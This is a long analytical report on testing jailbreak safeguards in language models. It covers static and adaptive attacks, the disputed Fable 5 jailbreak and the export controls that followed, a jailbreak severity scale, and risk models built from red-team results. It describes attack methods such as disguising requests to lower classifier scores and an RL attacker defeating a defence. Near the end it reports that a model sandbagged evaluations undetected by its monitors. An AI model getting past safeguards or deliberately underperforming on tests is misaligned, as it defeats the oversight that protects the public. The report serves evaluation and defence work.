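resilience gap = safe-response rate without jailbreaks − safe-response rate with jailbreaks.

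Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap separates the effect of the jailbreaks from a model's general willingness to answer harmful requests. A model that answers half of all harmful requests with or without a jailbreak would have a gap of zero, so readers need to see both rates.

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreaks than without. These models may be unusually robust, or they may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse regardless of the request, or fail to understand the disguised request. Maple and colleagues also found that their automatic judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. They say that the benchmark covers known attacks in a single message, with no adaptation.

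MLCommons does not publish the attacks because developers could train on them and criminals could use them. It lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers see the evidence. That seems a sensible compromise, though ordinary readers can't judge how old or difficult the attacks are.

A fixed test also imitates the least skilled attackers reasonably well, since they copy a jailbreak from a forum and try it unchanged. If a well-known prompt works, anyone can exploit it, and the developer can discover this without an adaptive test. Franco's low rates for static templates suggest that Anthropic has blocked most of the easiest attacks.

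### What a report should add to a static result

Suppose a developer reports that its new model resisted 99.9% of 10,000 known jailbreak prompts. Readers first need to know how old the prompts are, which models they originally worked on, and whether the developer trained the new model on them or on close variations. If it did, it should give a separate score for prompts from an attacker whose work it did not train on.

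The report should also show that the prompts work against some model. The simplest way is to run them on the same model without the safeguards, or on an older model if that isn't possible. If the unprotected model also resists 99.9% of the attacks, as GPT-5 Mini did with the AgentDojo template, the test provides no evidence that the safeguards help. Harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak can also show whether the model has merely learned to refuse that style.

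To support a claim of robustness, the developer also needs to test an attack designed around the system's particular safeguards, using the same version of the system, requests and judge as the fixed list. For both tests, the developer should report the share of requests on which the attack succeeded and the number of queries allowed. Ideally, the developer should also test an attacker that gets the same number of queries but can't see the replies. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the adaptive attack did better because it learned from the replies or because it had more tries.

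If the adaptive attack mostly fails, the developer should show that the same method works on an undefended model. *SecOPD* does this, and its 9.0% attack success rate is much more convincing next to the 97.9% for the undefended model. The attacker should train or search separately against each system, because an attack made for the undefended model and replayed on the protected one is just another fixed attack.

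A developer that can't do all this can still publish the static result with a narrower claim. For Fable 5, a fair claim would be that six well-known disguises almost never worked in Franco's test. Shortening that to "Fable 5 resists jailbreaks" would be misleading, because tree search succeeded on about one request in 20.

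## How findings lead to fixes, restrictions and withdrawals

When testers break a model's safeguards, the developer can repair them, delay the launch, limit who can use the model, or decide the attack is too minor to matter. If the model is already public, the developer can also withdraw it. The right choice depends on how much the attack would help a criminal, and companies, researchers and governments often disagree about that. In June 2026, one disagreement of this kind took Anthropic's newest models offline for almost three weeks.

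### From a report to a tested repair

The developer has to reproduce a reported attack before judging or fixing it. This can be difficult if the product sends requests to more than one model. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes sensitive requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also said that Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. Unlike screenshots, a record of which model wrote each answer and which safeguards were on could probably settle such a dispute.

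People who find jailbreaks also need somewhere to report them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes reports of universal jailbreaks and uses them to check whether the company's monitoring detects such attacks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to reports but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses with each other, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

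After reproducing an attack, the developer has to work out what an attacker would gain from it. It can check whether weaker public models would give the same answer, and whether the attack still works on harder requests. The argument over Fable 5 was largely about these two points.

A developer can often train a classifier to recognise a new attack more quickly than it can retrain the model, and without changing the model's other behaviour. It can also tighten safeguards for only some users. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Other users are unaffected, but this only helps if monitoring has already identified the attacker.

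The developer then has to test the repaired system. Repeating the reported attack shows whether the repair stops it, but a slightly different attack might still succeed, so testers also need to look for new ones. They should send harmless requests too, because the repaired system can easily block more legitimate work than the original did.

Some developers seem to skip even the basic step of testing new models against known jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so DeepSeek could have discovered the problem by running that one prompt. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject FAR.AI tested.

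### What company policies require

Many developers have a written policy for keeping their models' risks acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. These policies usually describe dangerous abilities and the protections that a model with those abilities needs.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development as well. Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. In response, OpenAI isolated it more strictly, encrypted saved copies, monitored everything it did internally and required it to pass an alignment test before staff could use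 it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons,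 and to how the company reviews its reports.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the change in version 3.0 of its framework, though it also calls the framework comparatively detailed and notes the company's commitment to third-party audits. It finds that company frameworks in general have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

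There are reasons for the missing numbers. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an advanced cyber ability today may be a common defensive practice later, and that finding a software flaw helps people who want to fix it as much as people who want to exploit it. But without a number, a successful jailbreak rarely forces a particular decision. Executives have to judge whether the safeguards are still good enough, and their company loses money if they delay a launch.

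### Releases that tests changed

The clearest case of an AI company holding back a model in 2026 resulted from tests of the model's abilities rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in April but kept it from the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) describes the later release of Fable 5, which has guardrails meant to prevent such use. These guardrails made the public release possible, so a serious failure in them would have removed the main reason for allowing it.

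Findings about safeguards have more often led to short delays and repairs. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It also corrected GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found that the model rarely refused one kind of biology request. OpenAI still launched the model in both cases, which suggests that a finding is most useful when it comes early enough for the developer to fix the problem.

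Sometimes testers can't confirm a repair before release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though the configuration problem described earlier had kept AISI from verifying its final cyber safeguards. The company could have delayed the release or limited the riskier abilities to vetted users until AISI had finished. Publishing the problem was still better than letting customers assume that AISI had approved the final version.

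### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. It made Fable 5 available to everyone, but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. AISI, bug-bounty hunters and other outside testers also attacked these safeguards.

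The safeguards have to distinguish between uses that can look very similar. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups and trains its classifiers to treat the groups differently.

| Type of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
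| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow |

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the last two groups the safety margin. It blocks them even though it knows most are harmless, because a classifier that stopped only obviously harmful requests would miss too many harmful requests that are well disguised.

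Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, giving 35 to a question about testing encryption and 95 to a request for ransomware. If it blocks everything from 80 up, an attacker who disguises the ransomware request well enough to lower its score by 20 points will get an answer. If it blocks everything from 30 up, the disguised request still scores 75 and is blocked. The same disguise would lower the encryption question to 15 and get it answered, but that does little harm. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users who ask about encryption without any disguise.

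Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's, so a reported jailbreak can defeat a classifier and still only reach material that the company would have preferred to allow. Anthropic calls such attacks minor. It distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. These distinctions are useful, but Anthropic also decides where the margin ends, so it has an incentive to classify an embarrassing jailbreak as minor.

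The boundary is particularly hard to set for finding software flaws. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, since defenders need to fix them, but not flaws that only Fable 5 would find. A classifier therefore has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, sometimes before anyone knows it exists. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

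### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch.

The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software could lose the service even if they had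 never signed in to Anthropic's site.

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Politico reported that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Officials may also have worried about a China-linked group getting access to Mythos through the jailbreak, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, but this rests on anonymous sources.

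The government had some reason to act quickly. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. Nobody could be sure within three days how much more the Amazon technique might unlock. If it had led to something worse, a slow response would have given attackers time to use it.

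An export control was a poor tool for this problem because it restricts people by nationality, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The control affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Anthropic also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A company can't easily fix or dispute a problem without knowing exactly what the government objects to.

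Critics also said the limits hurt people who protect computer systems. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the dilemma that the same tools can help attackers and defenders. The loss of Mythos 5 seems the harder part to justify. Anthropic had given it to trusted partners specifically to find and fix flaws, and they didn't need a jailbreak to use its cyber abilities. The concern about foreign access might justify some limits on Mythos 5, but the reported failure was in Fable 5's safeguards.

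### How much the technique gave away

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had enabled only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

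This makes the reported answers look much less alarming, because someone who wanted that demonstration could already get it from a Chinese model that the US order did not cover. The withdrawal could not have kept this information from foreign attackers, if that was its purpose.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique itself. Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on fairly easy flaws that many models could find. To learn how dangerous it was, testers would need to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find and measure how many of them the model finds when the technique is used. OpenAI does something similar when it runs a jailbroken model on a hard benchmark of browser exploits. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it published no scores from a test of this kind. Its explanation is plausible, but the company was also trying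 to get its main product back on sale.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It stops the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) and other press coverage repeated the 99% figure prominently.

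A persistent attacker would make many attempts. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The actual chance might be much lower if the classifier always blocks the same prompts. The figure also covers only one known technique, not new attacks.

CAISI's retest could have provided better evidence on new attacks. Its researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that they thought highly of both. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's announcement doesn't support that, since it mentions CAISI only in connection with the overall strength of the safeguards. The announcement also omits how long CAISI spent, which attacks it tried and whether any succeeded. If CAISI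 did consider the original safeguards so strong, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker in hindsight.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside evaluation published on July 29, measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks under identical conditions. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. So the government had taken one of the better-protected models off the market. It may still have chosen the right target, because a less capable model with weak safeguards may be less dangerous than a very capable one with good safeguards. But officials worried about jailbreaks should probably look at the whole market before restricting a single product.

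The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user, so people who pay for the best model still get an answer, but from an older one. When Resilient Cyber's writer used Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, this triggered its classifiers and the conversation switched to Opus 4.8.

This fallback also limits what the repair achieved. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and produce the exploit demonstration. An attacker whose request the new classifier blocks may therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless it refuses. The repair improves security more if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, a possibility Anthropic had played down.

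On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The Next Web reports that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fears that foreign competitors would catch up, but officials did not give that explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

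Developers can also loosen safeguards after launch. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% because so many were mistakes, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic still blocked some legitimate but risky work, such as virology and toxicology. A change this large calls for new attacks as well as new measurements of false refusals, because results from the launch version may no longer hold and disguised requests are more likely to get through when the safeguards block less.

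### What Anthropic promised the government

Lutnick said that, in return for the controls being lifted, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed but combines existing practice with new proposals.

For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give selected government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. Officials can then test both before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. This goes beyond the executive order of June 2, which covers what models can do but not how well their safeguards work.

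Anthropic will also investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the appropriate officials and share the new safeguards so the government can test them independently. It will send the government its reports on misuse before publishing them and take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It has also committed to dedicate teams to joint research, provide computing power for government tests, and work with other companies on a voluntary security standard.

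If Anthropic keeps these promises, officials should receive the company's analysis along with any finding like Amazon's, and could check a fix themselves. But the commitments don't cover what happens when the two sides disagree. Anthropic did not promise to delay a launch if government testers find a jailbreak, and the government did not promise to explain its evidence before restricting a model. Anthropic argues for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a lasting, transparent process.

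### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The Fable 5 dispute was partly about terminology, since Anthropic and the government could both call Amazon's technique a jailbreak and still disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a system for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

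The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is for findings that are only informational, and the other four run from low severity (CJS-1) through medium and high to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a domain expert, or that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
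- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

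If the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is.

A hypothetical researcher spends months developing a prompt that makes a protected model write an exploit for one unknown flaw in a popular email server. The exploit would save experts a lot of time, and the prompt works on the first try, but only for that flaw. She reports it privately to the developer. Later someone leaks the prompt, and eventually every security scanner can detect and demonstrate the flaw.

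| Axis | Private report | After the leak | Once every scanner finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | High | Not needed |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | Not needed |

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They would have good reason to raise it here, because Anthropic gives an unknown critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output serious enough to require a response by itself. They can also raise the level if no repair is likely soon or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it much more dangerous. In the last column, the rating falls to CJS-0 even though the model's behavior has not changed.

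Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but one that finds it today gives an attacker nothing new. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, the top of the scale, and a simple database attack copied from common tutorials as an example of CJS-0, the bottom.

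On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score at or near 0 for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. That score is sensible if the evidence is complete. But the scale gives great weight to the argument Anthropic had just been making in its own defence, so the score would be more convincing if other organisations measured the capability gain.

A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if its finder keeps it confidential, but another attacker may find it independently. Automated attacks make this more likely, since anyone can run a similar search. A private report should give the developer time to fix the problem, but a low score could make the developer less inclined to use that time.

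### Objections and later use

Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak could make a customer-service chatbot write something offensive, or make an agent with access to a company's main systems shut them down. Software security had a similar problem with CVSS, which rates how severe a flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer uses CVSS as the basis for how quickly federal agencies must fix flaws. A developer could rate the jailbreak once, but each customer would still have to consider what its own agents can reach.

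The other objection is that AI companies would be running a system that rates failures in their own products. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but the concern about conflicts of interest is fair. Gleave's complaint that companies dispute the severity of outsiders' findings would also apply to a scale on which the company assigns the score.

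Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how fast to respond. It says it will begin deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. An example would be a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

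Most of the visible work since July has gone into agreeing on a rating system rather than publishing ratings of particular jailbreaks. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system, modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap heavily with Anthropic's axes. A shared system would let a government compare findings across different companies' models. For a fair comparison, the companies would also have to agree on which existing tools count as the baseline, because a jailbreak that looks critical compared with last year's models can look trivial compared with this year's.

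## What a passed adaptive test does not show

A jailbreak found in testing gives the developer something to fix. If testers find none, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have lacked the skill, time or information to break them.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose an automated attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts on a new model and every one fails. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, then the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

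(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%.

Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound. The test result is therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, someone who made 100 more attempts of the same kind would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million attempts, all of them failures.

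The attempts may also not be fully independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 20 ideas with 50 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea tend to fail together, the evidence is closer to 20 attempts than 1,000. With 20 attempts, the upper bound is about 14%.

Even a correct calculation covers only attacks like those tried. A thousand failed role-play prompts are very weak evidence about an attack that splits a request across several conversations, and another million would hardly help. The test gives only a lower bound on the best possible attacker's success rate. If the testers succeed 20% of the time, the best attacker can do at least as well by copying them. If they never succeed, the lower bound is zero, which adds no information. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

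A failed attack is still some evidence that a system is secure, and how much depends on how often the same testers succeed elsewhere. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so it is reasonable to start out fairly sure that a new system has them too. Suppose you think there is a 95% chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and the testers find one 70% of the time when there is one to find. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to about 85%. If their success rate were 99%, it would fall to about 16%. Readers cannot tell which case they are in unless the report includes the testers' record.

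### How a test can make a model look too strong

A defence can pass an adaptive test because the attack was too weak. Data Sentinel is a defence that prompts a model to repeat a secret key and checks whether the incoming text distracts it. Its designers tried adaptive attacks, including the gradient method GCG, and reported that Data Sentinel missed almost none of them. Nasr and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that got past Data Sentinel in every case. The model carried out the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

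As with the tests described earlier, it is a warning sign if the report doesn't show the same method succeeding against an undefended model. The testers' motives also matter. Clymer and colleagues warn that red-teamers may get bored, or may own shares in the company and not want to delay the model's launch. In their hypothetical case, the developer pays contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards, drops those who do much worse than the others, and gives none of them equity.

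A defence may also have learned to resist one attacker in particular. Circuit Breakers and StruQ both train a model on generated attacks, and the reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues beat both every time. In earlier work on images, such training produced real robustness only when the developers kept optimising the attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they used. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red also keeps optimising the attacks during training, but it seems to have the same limit, since Astra improved far more against GPT-Red than against Gray Swan's attacks.

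If held-out attackers succeed much more often than familiar ones, that suggests the training has not generalized well. The problem is worse if the developer doesn't disclose which attackers supplied the training data. Even a held-out attacker can share its builders' blind spots, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends separating the red team from the people who develop the safeguards. OpenAI derived Astra's held-out multi-turn attackers from its own internal red-teaming, so they are a weaker check on such blind spots than an outside team would be.

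Users may also get a different system from the one the testers attacked. AISI's six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 beat its cyber safeguards, but OpenAI had updated them by launch. Configuration mistakes can also distort a test. OpenAI corrected Astra's health benchmark scores 19 days after release because it had set up the original test wrongly. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so outside researchers can't repeat a test later or be sure which version they tested.

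The same model can even have different safeguards in different products on the same day. For example, OpenAI monitors Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex for unauthorised actions, such as sending away private data. It does not do this in Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for software developers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report on each major deployment separately instead of once per model. Readers have reason to doubt a result if it comes without a model version, a date and a list of active safeguards, or if the developer changed something after the last test.

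A model can pass a test because the test ended too soon. Experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so a five-hour test by the same experts would not have found one. AISI spent months developing its automated attack on classifiers, so a four-week test could not have produced it from scratch. The most useful clue to whether a test was long enough is when the testers last made progress. If partial successes were still improving in the final days, more time would probably have helped. A long period without progress is more reassuring, though the testers may just have run out of ideas.

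Results also go out of date. An unchanged model that passed in January could fail in June because attacks have improved. Davies says that each time defenders improve, his team at AISI develops more sophisticated attacks.

Testers often measure success on harmless stand-ins, because real instructions for a weapon would be dangerous to collect and store. The results apply to real requests only if the safeguards treat both alike. A bluntly worded stand-in may be easy to block, while a real attacker could ask for something that looks like ordinary laboratory advice. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing stand-in tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with other tasks.

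OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks also rely on a stand-in, because ExploitBench uses known flaws and OpenAI mostly worries about unknown ones. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score, and it has built a newer set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. A jailbroken model's score on the old set is therefore uncertain evidence of how much it would help an attacker with a new flaw. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by showing that its safeguards block stand-in and real requests at similar rates when nobody is trying to bypass them.

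### When testers have it too easy

Tests can also make safeguards look weaker than they are, because no ordinary attacker gets the exemptions and inside information that OpenAI gave AISI.

For example, suppose testers who are exempt from bans find a jailbreak in six hours and trigger 40 flags. If the company normally bans an account after five flags and a replacement takes three hours to set up, eight bans would add 24 hours. The realistic figure would be about 30 hours, five times the reported one. Even that is rough, because testers who can't be banned have little reason to avoid flags. Clymer and colleagues propose a time penalty to give testers that reason, and they also ask experts to adjust for illegal ways of getting accounts, which a criminal can use but a hired team can't.

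Testers have other freedoms that real attackers lack. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, testers may work through the harmful requests in any order, starting with the easiest, while someone building a weapon needs particular answers at particular times. Testers who find a universal jailbreak could use it on every request within an hour. A real attacker would have to do laboratory work between answers, which gives the developer time to notice and block the technique. The hypothetical developer in the example updates its safeguards daily after release. During the test, it also updates them whenever a tester has obtained three answers, because its experts think a novice could not use more than three in a day.

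Making the testers' job easier can be sensible, as Google DeepMind argues, but nobody knows how large the advantage should be. A week with access to a classifier's scores might be equivalent to a month or a year of trial and error by outsiders, so readers can't assume that generous access makes up for a short test.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

"Experts needed 30 hours" does not tell a company whether to release a model. A safety case for misuse safeguards tries to get from that number to an estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues do this with what they call an uplift model, which compares the expected damage with and without the AI assistant. In each situation, the yearly risk is

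R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep going, so the integral is the average chance of success.

The red team's results come in through time. If a piece of work takes time w with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards for that work takes a further time e, then

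p_protected(w + e) = p_unprotected(w).

In other words, safeguards delay attackers but do not otherwise change what they can achieve.

Suppose ten people a year each spend 12 weeks on an attack. Without AI, each has a 0.5% chance of success. With an unprotected model, the chance is 1% after four weeks and 6% after 12. Red-teaming suggests that the safeguards would use up eight of the 12 weeks, leaving four for useful work, so the chance with the protected model is 1%.

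| Situation | Chance per attempt | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Unprotected model | 6% | 0.6 |
| Protected model | 1% | 0.1 |

The protected model adds 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. Without safeguards, the same model would add 0.55, or about one every two years. The developer multiplies the protected model's rate by the expected damage and compares the result with the risk it has decided to accept.

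This is clearly better than calling the safeguards "robust", because anyone who disagrees can dispute a particular number. However, the developer relies on experts' estimates for the number of attempts, people's persistence and the likely damage, and these are very hard to check. If 100 people try each year instead of the estimated ten, the added risk is ten times as high, and red-teaming would not reveal the mistake. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

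They also admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They assume a fixed number of attempts each year, but more people might try if they heard that the AI could help. They treat attempts as independent, but one person's published jailbreak can help everyone else. They also assume that an assistant affects risk only by saving time, but one that corrects mistakes might enable a novice to succeed who would otherwise have failed however long they worked. If a developer chooses cautious values for everything, the estimate may become so alarming that companies restrict useful models needlessly or stop taking such estimates seriously.

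The largest danger in the example is that someone posts a working universal jailbreak, which would cut the eight weeks of delay to almost nothing and raise the added risk towards 0.55 attacks a year. The developer has to keep testing after release and act before the risk rises that far. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues that used illustrative numbers, risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that could respond within one month had enough time. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers.

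It also assumes that harm takes a long time to cause. That may be reasonable for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, but a prompt injection can empty a bank account in one exchange, and a capable model may write an exploit within hours. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem. This gap is serious in 2026 because cyber misuse is one of developers' main concerns.

Another part of the 2025 argument has since weakened. A safety case depends on the model behaving in tests as it would after release, and the argument relied on the premise that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI now reports that Astra can deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing Astra to evade the monitors, so the finding isn't evidence that Astra misled the people testing its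 safeguards. But a new safety case would need current evidence on whether the model can fake good behaviour in testing.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, and calls for more research on how that difficulty relates to overall risk. *Second Key Update*, an international panel report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), also finds important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models change too quickly for realistic testing. For now, the uplift model is probably more useful for comparing two sets of safeguards, or for finding which assumption matters most, than for deciding whether the risk is one attack every 20 years or one every five.

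### Secrecy and independence

Companies have good reason to keep some details private. Criminals could use a working jailbreak, and a list of the exact requests that worry a biosecurity team could help someone plan an attack. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report and leaves out some of its details, including information attackers might use. The company also keeps its detailed biological scenarios private, but showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

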